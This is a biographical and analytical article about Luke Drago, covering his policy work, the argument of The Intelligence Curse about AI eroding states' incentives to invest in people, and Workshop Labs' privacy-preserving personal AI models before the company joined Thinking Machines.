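# Luke Drago: his career from election campaigns to The Intelligence Curse, Workshop Labs and Thinking Machines

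## Education and early career, as his profiles record them

Luke Drago is an American writer on the economics and politics of advanced AI, best known as the co-author, with Rudolf Laine, of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from April 2025. Its central claim is that once AI produces most value, states and companies lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago has also written on this subject for TIME. He and Laine founded Workshop Labs, a company that joined the AI developer Thinking Machines in April 2026. His current profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers where he and Laine share a research stream, lists him as a member of technical staff at Thinking Machines.

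Drago uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The wording follows OpenAI's definition, part of which appears in *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I*, BlueDot Impact's notice for an online discussion that Drago co-hosted. The definition is based on the work a machine can do, so it makes jobs central to the subject. Before he became known as a writer, Drago worked in AI governance, the study and practice of steering AI through laws, institutions and company rules.

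Few dates in his career are firm, and the firm ones all fall after 2023:

- 16 May 2024: the youth campaign group Encode, then called Encode Justice, launches AI 2030, a policy platform with Drago among its authors.
- February 2025: BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety, schedules a round of its course on the economics of AI. Drago led its work on that subject.
- 9 April 2025: Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, announce a plan to build AI models tuned to individual people.
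- Later in April 2025: *The Intelligence Curse* comes out.
- 30 May 2025: Drago publishes *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, the one essay on TIME's *Luke Drago* page.
- April 2026: Workshop Labs joins Thinking Machines.

### Oxford and North Carolina

Almost the only sources for Drago's life before 2024 are short biographies that give no dates. The fullest on his early life is *Luke Drago*, from the board page of the YIP Institute, a youth policy organisation that calls itself nonpartisan. According to this entry, he comes from Charlotte, North Carolina, and studies Politics and History at St Edmund Hall, a college of the University of Oxford. A second YIP Institute page has nearly the same text under the heading "Frmr. SVP, Policy" (former senior vice-president for policy). Neither page gives the years he held the post or describes what he did in it.

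The two YIP Institute pages describe Drago as a current Oxford student, while his MATS profile says he "studied History & Politics" there. None of the three mentions a degree or graduation year, so they don't establish whether he graduated.

According to the YIP Institute's pages, Drago "worked on" campaigns at every level of government, from local to presidential. According to his MATS profile, he managed winning local election campaigns in North Carolina. The two accounts are compatible, but neither describes him as managing a campaign above the local level.

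Drago describes how this began in the opening of his essay *On Turning 24*, which is preserved in a newsletter index, Reletter's *Luke Drago*. At 17, he was an intern on his "first real political campaign". The candidate, whom he calls Ken, was a long shot and only four years older than he was. Drago writes that he is not sure why he thought he could help Ken win. He was 22 in May 2024, so the internship took place between 2018 and 2020.

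According to the YIP Institute's profile, he successfully advocated for several policy initiatives, including "a historic local investment into attainable housing". Attainable housing usually means homes that people on middle incomes can afford. The profile does not give the amount, the year or the body that approved the money, or describe what his advocacy involved.

No independent record of the campaigns or the housing work has come to light, which means little by itself because local campaign staff seldom make the news. The number of races he managed, the offices at stake and the margins of victory are therefore unknown, and his own biography is the only source for describing the campaigns as "winning".

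### Encode and the AI 2030 platform

Encode is better documented, because newspapers covered the group and its main document is public. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice and was 19 when it launched its AI 2030 platform. At the time, the group described itself as the world's first and largest youth movement for human-centred AI, with 1,000 young members. It lobbied legislators, ran public education and organised students. It has since become a more conventional advocacy organisation, with lawyers and policy advisers in Washington and California. Two of Drago's co-authors on the platform, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, are now its co-executive directors.

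BlueDot Impact's event notice lists Drago as a member of Encode's leadership team. A South China Morning Post article from the week after the launch, *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, describes him as an "AI and democracy advisor" based in the UK and a co-author of the platform. The platform itself lists him as one of five authors. An outside source therefore confirms that he worked with the group and helped to write the document. There is no record of how long he stayed or whether he was paid.

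*AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) lists 22 demands for governments and companies to meet by the end of the decade. Nine concern trust and disinformation, four civil rights, three the economy, two autonomous weapons and four international cooperation. Some are modest, such as clear disclosure of AI-generated political advertising. Others would need new international institutions: a treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons, a global authority to set safety standards and monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware, and a research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the meantime, *AI 2030* calls for national governments to track the training of the largest models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable.

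Revanur and colleagues begin the economics section by saying that AI may create jobs or may bring on a "post-work reality" for which no society has prepared. Their main evidence is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, which they cite as finding that automation accounts for more than half of the growth since 1980 in the American wage gap between more and less educated workers. They expect inequality to rise further as AI concentrates market power. They think the labour markets of the Global South will suffer most and low-wage workers everywhere are the most exposed, though they consider white-collar jobs at serious risk too.

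The authors therefore made three demands. Governments should redirect research money towards AI that extends what people can do instead of replacing them, such as tutoring systems and precision medicine. They should also set up a global retraining fund, mainly for the Global South and less educated workers. The authors called reskilling an important first step but "no silver bullet". If conditions become bad enough, governments should be willing to consider larger measures, such as a universal basic income or cooperative ownership.

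Retraining and basic income both depend on governments being willing to spend money on their citizens. The platform largely assumes that willingness, or at least that campaigners can win it. A year later Drago and Laine were arguing that AI would erode it. The concern about work was already present in 2024, and the section even warns of "human disempowerment" as a possible by-product of the race for capability, but it doesn't explain why a government might lose that willingness. It is also unclear how much of the section Drago wrote, because the document credits its five authors jointly and doesn't specify who drafted which part.

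BlueDot Impact's event notice adds that the economics section "was endorsed by Nobel Prize winner Daron Acemoglu". Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was an early signatory of AI 2030. A forum post from about a day after the launch, also titled *AI 2030*, lists him among more than 300 signatories. But the platform's own list shows him as a supporter of the whole document, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, with no note tying his name to one part. He may have told the authors that he backed the economics in particular, but no public statement saying so has turned up. He signed before he won the Nobel in October 2024.

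In the press Drago spoke more about diplomacy than jobs. He told the South China Morning Post that Washington and Beijing had both been open to dialogue on catastrophic risk, and he thought the subject ripe for cooperation. He was encouraged that they were talking more often, "though more really must and can be done". He was also hopeful about what AI could do for poorer countries in health care, farming and education. He was speaking as an advocate a few days before an international summit in Seoul, and it would be a mistake to read a settled theory into his remarks.

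### Teaching economists at BlueDot Impact

Drago's next known job was at BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, funded by philanthropy, that runs online courses to bring people into work on AI safety. MATS lists his role there as "AI governance and AI economics lead". According to the event notice, he "led the design and implementation" of the AI economics curriculum. His part in the AI governance course is less clear, as the same notice lists a colleague, Josh Landes, as running its most recent edition.

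The course that matches the description is BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI*. Transformative AI is the field's term for systems that would change society on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. BlueDot designed the course for people with a background in economics, whether from graduate study, academia, government or industry, and required no technical knowledge. It lasted nine weeks, at about five hours a week. In each of the first five weeks, participants read for two or three hours and then met by video for a two-hour discussion, in groups of about six with a facilitator. They spent the last four weeks on a project of their choice.

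The syllabus covered the technical foundations of AI, possible economic futures, and the effects of AI on markets, labour and growth. The event notice and the MATS profile link Drago to the curriculum, but BlueDot's announcement does not name him. Each place cost the organisation roughly £600, and participants could choose whether to pay. BlueDot Impact also offered a five-day version, the *Economics of TAI Fast-Track*, for people with less time. Each course had 20 places.

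AI 2030 had bypassed the experts and appealed to world leaders, drawing part of its authority from its authors' age, since they spoke for the generation that would live with the results. The BlueDot course was aimed at the experts themselves, on the view that economists would help decide how well society prepared and that many of them had yet to study the question. Around the same time, Drago was also advising university students, who were much closer to his own age. In a blog post called *Now is the Time for Moonshots*, he argued that they should turn down the traditional prestigious careers, given how much AI might change.

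He does not seem to have stayed at BlueDot long. According to his biography in the event notice, he had given up his "recent role", presumably the one at BlueDot, to work full-time on how people can still matter once AGI exists. The notice is undated, but it calls Acemoglu a Nobel winner, so it dates from after October 2024. It mentions neither *The Intelligence Curse* nor Workshop Labs, so it probably predates both. That suggests the winter or early spring of 2025, which fits the post of 9 April, in which Drago and Laine were already inviting readers to work with them.

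## How The Intelligence Curse was written and what it argues

### Two essays and a series

*The Intelligence Curse* grew out of two essays that Laine and Drago published within a week of each other. On 28 December 2024 Laine, writing as L Rudolf L on his Substack blog No Set Gauge, published an essay on who would hold power once AI could do most paid work. The blog version was titled *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, and the forum version *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024). Many readers took "capital" to mean only money, so he added a note restating his point. He argued that when AI can replace labour, non-human inputs such as factories and data centres become more important relative to people. Society then has less reason to care about people, and those who already hold power become harder to dislodge.

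Drago was working in the same office building. He told the Limitless Podcast that the two talked several times shortly after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that made AGI look only a few years off. Laine was already drafting his essay. Drago had noticed a similarity to the resource curse, in which some states that live on oil or mineral income tend to neglect their citizens' welfare and political voice. On 3 January 2025 he posted his own essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He quoted Laine at length and thanked him for reviewing the draft.

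The January essay includes a forecast that the later series leaves out. Drago put the chance of AGI existing within 1 to 20 years at more than 90%, and added that even ten years felt "way too long". The curse would begin once there was widely available AI that did most economic work better, faster, more cheaply and more reliably than people. He expected the outcome to be locked in within 1 to 5 years of that point. For the first range he pointed to further reading and the AI companies' stated goals, but he did not explain how he reached the second, which makes the problem urgent. Both forecasts are hard to check, because the first runs until 2045 and the second starts from an event whose date people could dispute.

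Drago also criticized his own earlier work, dismissing the AI 2030 platform's call for larger economic measures as "policy-speak" for having no idea what to do. In January he had little to add except a promise of solutions in a later post. He and Laine spent the next three or four months looking for them.

The joint series, *The Intelligence Curse*, followed on 24 April. In the forum post announcing it, the authors wrote that most of the content was new and that they had "heavily reworked" the rest. That is fair for the series as a whole, but the chapter that defines the curse keeps whole paragraphs of Drago's January text with only light edits. One important edit weakened his claim that resource wealth leads to abject poverty, changing "in most cases" to "in many cases".

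Drago and Laine (2025) share the byline for all seven chapters of *The Intelligence Curse* and do not say who wrote which, but their earlier writing shows where some of the material came from. The chapter on capital comes from Laine's December essay and the definition of the curse from Drago's. The chapter on company hierarchies expands a thought experiment from Drago's January post, and he told the Limitless Podcast that a rough draft was on his blog. In that draft, the diagram of a firm shrank to nothing, and Laine suggested showing the AI that replaces the staff. The chapters on the social contract and on remedies are mostly new, and how the two divided the work on them is unknown.

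### Why people would lose their leverage

Drago and Laine give two reasons why states and companies look after people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings gains from schools, roads, fair courts and a safety net that lets people take risks. Technology firms needed programmers, who could easily leave, so they offered them large salaries and even free laundry.

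If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, a state loses its financial reason to fund schools. It could collect its revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and a school would no longer pay for itself in future taxes. The Intelligence Curse uses this point to answer the common objection that people will always want human teachers. Parents will want them, it argues, but probably no one with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

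Laine's chapter adds that wealth will buy more than it does now. Rich investors currently struggle to turn money into results, because talent is rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. An AI researcher can be copied for anyone who can afford the computing power, so people who start with ability but no money would lose their usual way to get ahead. Laine doesn't expect politics to reduce the resulting inequality. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality in which large reductions came only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. His best case is a society like Norway's, but richer, more unequal and much more static.

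If most people have no income, it is unclear who buys what the machines make. The Intelligence Curse argues that companies and states can trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another, so cafés would close while data centres multiplied. This shows that an economy could keep running without ordinary customers, but not that it would grow as fast, which The Intelligence Curse does not model.

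The whole argument depends on the premise that institutions follow material incentives in the long run. Drago and Laine support this with *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper on competition between states. In its account, bronze was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, which concentrated power in their hands. Iron later armed whole armies of foot soldiers, so power spread out and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such pressure for a time, but they expect states that resist it to lose ground to states that don't.

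### Oil states as a precedent

The Intelligence Curse uses the resource curse as a modern case in which a government's income does not depend on its people's work. A ruler who can pay for everything with exports needs little more than a road from the mine to the port. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, by the figure the paper cites, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

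*The Intelligence Curse* argues that the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. Oil states still need people to run the army and the civil service, and they have a reason to diversify before the oil runs out. Advanced AI could staff both, and it would keep improving rather than run out.

The Intelligence Curse uses Norway as its main example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service before it found oil. The Intelligence Curse cites Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. The lesson for AI is to strengthen institutions before AGI arrives. The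 other way out is to build an economy around human work, as Saudi Arabia is now attempting, but AGI would weaken the incentive to do that.

Oman is a more awkward case. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare it with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income, just over $8,000 per person, between 1995 and 2014. Under Oman's sultan, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt provide welfare to keep the peace.

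In their interview with the Limitless Podcast, the authors named Oman alongside Norway as a state that "broke the curse". The Intelligence Curse makes the more careful claim that Oman resisted the curse's effects without breaking it. It argues that Oman's rulers still have the incentive to neglect people and could return to repression, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would remove the threat of revolt that made them generous.

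The Intelligence Curse says the curse is taking hold when a state's revenue starts to resemble a resource exporter's. But by the paper's own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Congo gets about a third from mining, so this measure barely distinguishes its best case from its worst. A commenter on the April announcement objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove that institutions made the difference. One of the authors replied by citing several scholars who trace the curse to incentives, and noted that one of them, Terry Lynn Karl, had nearly 5,000 citations. The reply shows that the explanation is standard, but not how much of Norway's success it accounts for.

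### Pyramid replacement inside one firm

The Intelligence Curse predicts that people will lose their jobs through "pyramid replacement", in which AI replaces a firm's staff from the entry level upwards. Its example is a large white-collar company that hires a class of graduates every year, gives them simple tasks and promotes some of them. In the example, a new AI system in 2030 does any junior task 20% faster and 10% better than an employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less.

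The firm starts by hiring fewer graduates, which saves money without the trouble of layoffs, and stops hiring them altogether as the systems improve. Then a recession or a bad quarter gives managers a reason to cut the remaining junior staff. AI takes over middle management next and then senior management, until only the top executives are left to direct it. In a few firms, the board finally replaces the executives too, a step the authors call their most speculative.

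The order depends partly on AI having been better at short tasks than long ones when they wrote, since junior staff do more short tasks. It also depends on executives, who decide whom to replace and are unlikely to start with themselves. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago said he thought the model was most likely to be wrong about the middle of the pyramid, because companies might find it easier to automate management first. Regulation, unions and inertia could slow the replacement of workers, but he and Laine expect competition to speed it up. They still thought most people would have jobs a year after AGI arrived.

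In a 10 September 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, Drago mentioned a new paper that found falling employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in fields exposed to AI, including software, though he said he had only skimmed it. The finding fits the first stage of the model, but firms would also hire fewer junior workers if AI never went on to replace senior ones.

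### Avert, diffuse, democratize

The Intelligence Curse proposes a remedy in three parts, called avert, diffuse and democratize. It starts with averting AI catastrophes because of the political reaction they could provoke. If AI helped someone cause a pandemic, it predicts that governments would lock the technology down, and whoever had sole access to AGI would then control most of the economy. It therefore opposes both a global authority with power over AI training and a single national project to build AGI. It calls instead for technical protections, publicly funded on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme. These include screening DNA orders, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, proving mathematically that software is secure, and researching how to keep AI systems under control.

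Diffusion means getting AI to individuals and small firms. In the short term, the authors want tools that make workers more productive and leave decisions to them. They emphasize tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a job, which is hard to write down or collect as data. Later, when people can rarely compete with AI directly, each person would have AI agents closely aligned to their judgement. The agents would earn money for that person, and the state would tax those earnings as personal income. The authors also want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

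The third part is about institutions. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures that can keep up with a government using AI. It also recommends that states prepare for many people having no economic role, perhaps with a public fund that owns shares in automated companies and pays citizens directly.

Diffusion is the hardest part to reconcile with the diagnosis. If competition drives firms to replace people, it is not obvious why they would choose tools that keep people employed. A LessWrong commenter had already written in January that it was hard to think of any such technology. The authors reply that assisting workers can be more profitable while AI is poor at long, vague tasks, and they cite the success of the coding tool Cursor. In April 2025 they expected this period to last at least a few years. They describe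 such tools as a way to gain time and concede that they are not a permanent fix. Much therefore depends on whether ownership of AI spreads quickly enough in the meantime.

### Objections and Drago's replies

Some readers of the January essay rejected the comparison with oil. One argued that an oilfield keeps roughly the same value whatever its owner does, while an AI company has to keep spending because rivals are constantly building something stronger or cheaper, so it cannot live on rent from what it already has. Another thought AGI might become a powerful actor with aims of its own. Drago answered that he was comparing incentives and did not expect AGI to behave literally like a resource. He also expected companies and governments to build systems that obey them.

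That is a good answer to the complaint about the metaphor. A footnote to his essay makes clear that it is only an assumption when the objection is that AI could escape control. The point about competition weakens the argument less than it first seems to. Even if competition drives the price of AI down to its cost, employers still have a cheaper alternative to staff, and the state still loses income tax. By September, Drago himself was describing cheap, competitive AI as necessary but not sufficient for breaking the curse.

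Another commenter argued that politicians have some goodwill, and that governments protected the elderly from Covid at great economic cost. Drago countered with the expanded US child tax credit of 2021. By his figures, it lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty and cut child poverty nearly in half, but Congress still let it lapse. The example shows that a successful welfare programme can disappear within a year or so. It is weaker evidence for his theory, because those children were future workers and taxpayers, so the state failed to renew the credit despite having the financial incentive that he thinks keeps people safe.

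Other commenters raised objections that the example doesn't address. Abundance might make supporting everyone so cheap that a few generous people could pay for it. Many of the failed oil states were also poor before they struck oil, whereas a rich democracy would have to take away schools and pensions that its people already have. The series discusses basic income and warns that a state funding it by taxing AI companies could fall behind its rivals. That is a reason to expect pressure on welfare, but it doesn't show that voters would lose.

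Gus Docker, who hosts the Future of Life Institute's podcast, asked why everyone could not live as pensioners do. Drago answered, in the transcript republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, that pensioners have paid into the system for 40 years and won their protections when workers could still bargain. He did not want a world of "pensioners forever" who depend on the next election. This reply is partly right because it explains how pensions came about, but pensioners today keep them largely by voting, which is the second source of leverage in his own theory. To complete the argument, he needs to show that votes lose their force once voters have no economic value. He offers history, such as the barons whose property let them force Magna Carta on the king, and the close correlation between prosperity and democracy. Both are suggestive, but neither tests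 what an established democracy would do if its voters lost their economic value.

Docker also brought up the economists' point that earlier technologies raised wages over time. Drago's reply here is more convincing. He said that past machines did not replace people's main advantage, the ability to think and act on their thinking, while AI companies openly aim to build systems that do everything a person can. An extra worker adds a lot to output in a factory full of machines, but would add almost nothing in an economy where AI does all the work.

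The reply holds if automation is complete. If some valuable tasks remain out of reach, wages could recover, as they do in one scenario from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose modelling the series cites. The series also quotes the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125. Those odds are alarming, but less certain than the series' claim that wages plummet "by default". In January Drago also promised a separate answer to the comparative advantage argument, which says people can gain from trade even with someone better at everything. Barnett's reasoning supplies much of that answer, because it suggests people might still find work, but at a wage too low to live on.

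After the April series, a commenter made a different criticism, that the authors had put too much weight on slow economic forces when people were more likely to lose control through a coup, propaganda or lobbying aided by AI. One of the authors replied that fast technical change and political crises speed up economic pressure, and that leaders can see it coming and act early. The commenter answered that all of this would speed up coups just as much. That seems right, and it leaves open which threat should take priority. The authors' better point is that a coup becomes easier when its leaders no longer need the population to work or fight.

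The best-known published response, Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, addresses Laine's half of the argument. Alexander called the essay on capital "great" and explained why inequality might become fixed. If AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate, and nobody can overtake anyone else by working. But equal returns keep fortunes in proportion only if their owners also spend and give away the same share, and heirs seldom do. Drago's claim about governments does not depend on this, since a state could neglect its people whether or not the same families stayed rich.

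### Career advice

Pyramid replacement also helps explain why Drago argues against prestigious careers in *Now is the Time for Moonshots*. A graduate who joins a large firm and plans to climb for twenty years enters at the level Drago expects AI to replace first. The last chapter of the series tells young people to "get ambitious" and start companies that keep humans economically relevant. In the September interview, Drago also recommended that people guard their know-how and build careers no one else has. The advice suits people who could recover from failure, and he gives no estimate of how many would succeed. Laine later regretted not doing more to stop readers from treating his essay as a reason to accumulate money at AI companies or in quantitative finance.

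## Workshop Labs and the move to Thinking Machines

### Why two essayists started a company

Drago and Laine followed the advice in their last chapter and started a company, Workshop Labs, which set out to tune AI models to individual people. In the interview that the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025, Drago said they had come to it almost by accident. They had been doing research in public and realised they needed to propose a technical agenda, and then they wanted to carry out parts of it themselves. Workshop Labs went through the first San Francisco programme of Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator for AI security start-ups.

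Drago explained the choice with the example of social media. A government can restrict the most addictive features, but regulation has limits, and people can also install an app such as Opal to regain control of their attention. He wanted Workshop Labs to do something similar for work by selling a tool that kept people in the economy, at a time when many companies were building tools that would push them out. He thought this could become one of the largest markets in history. AI 2030, by contrast, had addressed its demands to governments and companies.

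In the transcript republished by The Cognitive Revolution, Drago said the company's thesis was that AI progress would come to depend on good data about tacit knowledge and local circumstances, such as an opportunity someone notices because they are there. He said AI companies already wanted this data, so they were building their systems into web browsers and asking experts to help design training tasks. But he said workers still held most of it, on their laptops and in their daily routines. Workshop Labs would take an existing model, tune it on one person's data and lock it so that only that person could use it.

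Drago was most hopeful about small firms. He said that half of Americans work at small and medium-sized businesses, where most people on the team do something that matters. A large company can learn a routine task from the records of hundreds of employees, which a small one doesn't have. He hoped that models trained on what a few people know would let small firms match the efficiency that large ones get from their size.

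Tacit knowledge protects a worker partly because nobody has written it down. The plan weakens that protection, because once a model has learned the knowledge, someone could steal, sell or demand the copy. A personal model is therefore safer than an ordinary chatbot only if its security works. Drago saw the danger, and had already written an essay called *Data is the New Social Security Number*, which Reletter lists. He told the interviewer, Gus Docker, that people who were careless with their data in the next ten years could be giving a company the means to automate their jobs, whereas in 2015 most people who guarded theirs got nothing for it but worse adverts.

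### How the lock was meant to work

Drago outlined the design before the company had released a product. The user's data would travel to the servers encrypted and stay that way until it reached a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that hides data even from the machine's operator. He planned to use Nvidia's version. Software inside the sealed area would decrypt the data, and users could check what code was running there. The company could also encrypt the finished model's weights, the numbers set during training, before storing them.

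The check on the code is called attestation. In a typical system, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The user's software compares this fingerprint with the published code's fingerprint and sends data only if they match. If Workshop Labs secretly added a line that copied everyone's emails to another server, the fingerprint would change and the user's software would not send any data.

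Drago overstated the protection when he said that with such a system there would be "literally nothing I can do" to misuse the data. Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to know that it is harmless. A forum essay on similar systems, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, points out that users must also trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Even so, the design is much better than a privacy policy, which a company can rewrite whenever it likes.

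Encryption also protects only the person who holds the key. If an employer buys the system and controls the account, the employer can still access the worker's knowledge, even though the AI company can't. In the interview, Docker said that managers will want to train models on what their staff know to cut labour costs, and that staff may refuse to share it. Drago agreed that this was one of the new tensions in the economy, then turned to small businesses, where he thought each person's knowledge counted for more. He did not explain how an employee of a large firm would keep control of their knowledge.

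### Docker's doubts

Docker doubted that people would keep their data private once someone offered to buy it. His example was a maths PhD student on a low salary who could earn hundreds of dollars for each step-by-step proof. Drago answered that a private product has to be better than the alternatives, because hardly anyone will choose a worse tool for privacy. He called Apple a "privacy second" company, one that most customers choose for other reasons. He also doubted that AI companies would pay everyone on earth a couple of hundred dollars, though he thought they might need data on that scale.

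His point about quality is sensible, but his point about cost is weak. Paying $200 to each of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would cost about $32 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. They would not need to pay everyone. If a thousand accountants sell what they know, a model trained on it competes with all the accountants who kept their knowledge private. Each seller gets the whole payment but suffers only a small part of the harm, so a tool that protects one person at a time cannot solve the problem alone.

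Docker also had doubts about advertising. An AI agent that books a hotel might favour one that pays the agent's maker, and experience with social media suggests that people will accept this in return for a free service. Drago agreed that this was the default future and said it was why his company existed. He thought a model should answer in the user's interest or tell the user when it wasn't. He again cited Apple, which makes money by selling devices and so has a reason to make them work for their owners, but he conceded that the apps on those devices carry adverts. A personal AI would do much of what apps do now, so the comparison could just as easily suggest that it would be full of adverts.

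Docker also asked how Workshop Labs would keep to its mission, since OpenAI's founders had also wanted to spread the benefits of AI and prevent a monopoly, and he thought that vision had degraded over time. Drago said he thought about this more than most things and described three safeguards. First, Workshop Labs was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Its purpose was to enhance economic opportunity, which Drago considered more specific than a promise that AI would benefit people. Second, the company hired for commitment to the mission. Third, its privacy technology was supposed to make it impossible for the company to use people's data against them, even if its leaders later wanted to.

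### What the company built

Drago expected to show the product in autumn 2025. A test copy of Workshop Labs' website, *AI that makes you irreplaceable*, describes a personal AI called Garden. Users would add their emails, documents and calendar, and Garden would learn their voice, style and subjects, keep updating itself, and remind them of ideas and connections they might have missed. This sounds more like an assistant with a good memory than the tool for competing at work that Drago had described. The company promises "complete privacy" on the site, and the test copy ran on servers of Tinfoil, which offers AI computing inside sealed processors, so Workshop Labs was at least trying out that kind of hardware.

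In March 2026, Workshop Labs staff announced code for tuning Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone may download such a model, but few people have the software to retrain one so large. A team member, addiefoote8, wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had started with an existing training program, PrimeRL, added Kimi to it and checked the results against Moonshot's own service.

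Kimi consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The first version was slow because it split the whole model across the processors and reassembled the parts as it needed them, which works badly for this kind of model when memory is short. The team added a method that keeps different experts on different processors and sends the text to them. With other improvements, this raised the speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens (word fragments) per second on a single machine with eight Nvidia processors. That cut the time for a million tokens from more than two hours to two and a half minutes.

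The 53-fold gain is relative to the team's own first attempt, so it doesn't show how far ahead of other companies they were. But addiefoote8 also wrote that the code was cheaper per token than anything on the market, including Tinker, a tuning service from Thinking Machines. Drago's plan for a separate model for each person is practical only if tuning is cheap.

Drago joined the same discussion to explain why the code was not yet public. The team was checking whether much faster training on small sets of processors would make it easier for someone to build a model that helps with biological weapons. He expected it would not, and hoped to release the code within two weeks. It is unclear whether the company did so. The check was consistent with the essay series, which called for AI to be widely available but put averting catastrophes first.

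When Workshop Labs announced its move in April, it said the things it had built included private post-training and fast training of trillion-parameter models. Post-training is the further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or fit it to a task or user, and doing this privately was central to the September plan. No user numbers are public, so it is unclear whether many people ever had a personal model of their own.

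### Joining Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines with other former OpenAI staff. According to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, the company raised $2 billion in its first five months, before it had a product. It then released Tinker, which lets developers tune models without managing the many processors involved. Thinking Machines says on its website that it aims to make AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable".

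Blockchain.News' *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs* (2026) dates the announcement to 13 April. The headline describes the deal as an acquisition, while according to Drago's MATS profile, Workshop Labs "joined" the larger company. The companies have not disclosed the terms, so the price is unknown, as is what happened to Garden and any data its users provided.

The two companies had similar aims. Workshop Labs advertised for staff to build AI that "augments rather than replaces" people. A month before the deal, Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) described Thinking Machines as focused on tools that work directly with humans, rather than full automation. The deal also made practical sense, because Thinking Machines already sold model tuning and Workshop Labs had just announced code that it said could tune models more cheaply. Thinking Machines also had far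 more money and computing power than a start-up could expect.

Drago is now a member of technical staff at Thinking Machines, and Laine has the same title, according to his MATS profile. AI companies give this title to engineers and researchers at many levels, so it indicates little about how senior either man is or what he works on. They also mentor new researchers together in MATS's funded twelve-week programme. Both list forecasting and strategy, and structural risks to society, as focus areas, and Drago also lists policy and governance. The profiles are undated, but neither man is known to have changed jobs since.

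### How the move fits Drago's views

Thinking Machines set out its philosophy in July 2026 in an unsigned essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The essay cites *The Intelligence Curse* for the claim that those in power stop caring about people once they need nothing from them. Much of the rest is also close to Drago and Laine's thinking. The essay draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gave them the title for their April 2025 post. Hayek argued that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among the people who do the work. Thinking Machines concludes that AI should be just as scattered, with different groups training their own models instead of renting the same one.

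The company released its first model, the open-weight Inkling, that same month. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines acknowledged Inkling was not the strongest model available and promoted it as one businesses could customise. Drago had argued in the September interview that without open-weight models, a few companies could charge whatever they liked for AI. He thought the realistic choice was between one owner of powerful AI and many, and he much preferred many. On that view, having another company train and publish strong models is an improvement.

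The July essay also commits Thinking Machines to building models that "compete on the frontier". This is harder to reconcile with Drago's warnings, because a stronger model that anyone can tune is also a better replacement for staff. Thinking Machines replies that human knowledge and machine intelligence increase each other's value. Its example is Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its production line in 2014 to develop the skills to teach the machines. But a factory may need fewer craftsmen once they have taught the machines. The company also accepts that a machine should do whatever it can do reliably on its own, which is the point at which junior staff lose their jobs in pyramid replacement.

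Drago and Thinking Machines also differ over who owns the customised model. Drago promised a model that would be loyal to one person and that nobody could sell to that person's boss. Thinking Machines also wants individuals to shape AI, but when it explains how it will make money, it describes organisations that own models and tailor them to their goals. It argues that this gives it good incentives, since it earns more when its customers stay distinctive. Those incentives may serve the customers, but they do not protect the customers' employees, whose knowledge could end up in a model that the firm owns. Drago had said in September that AI would move up the corporate hierarchy as companies captured more of what their staff know.

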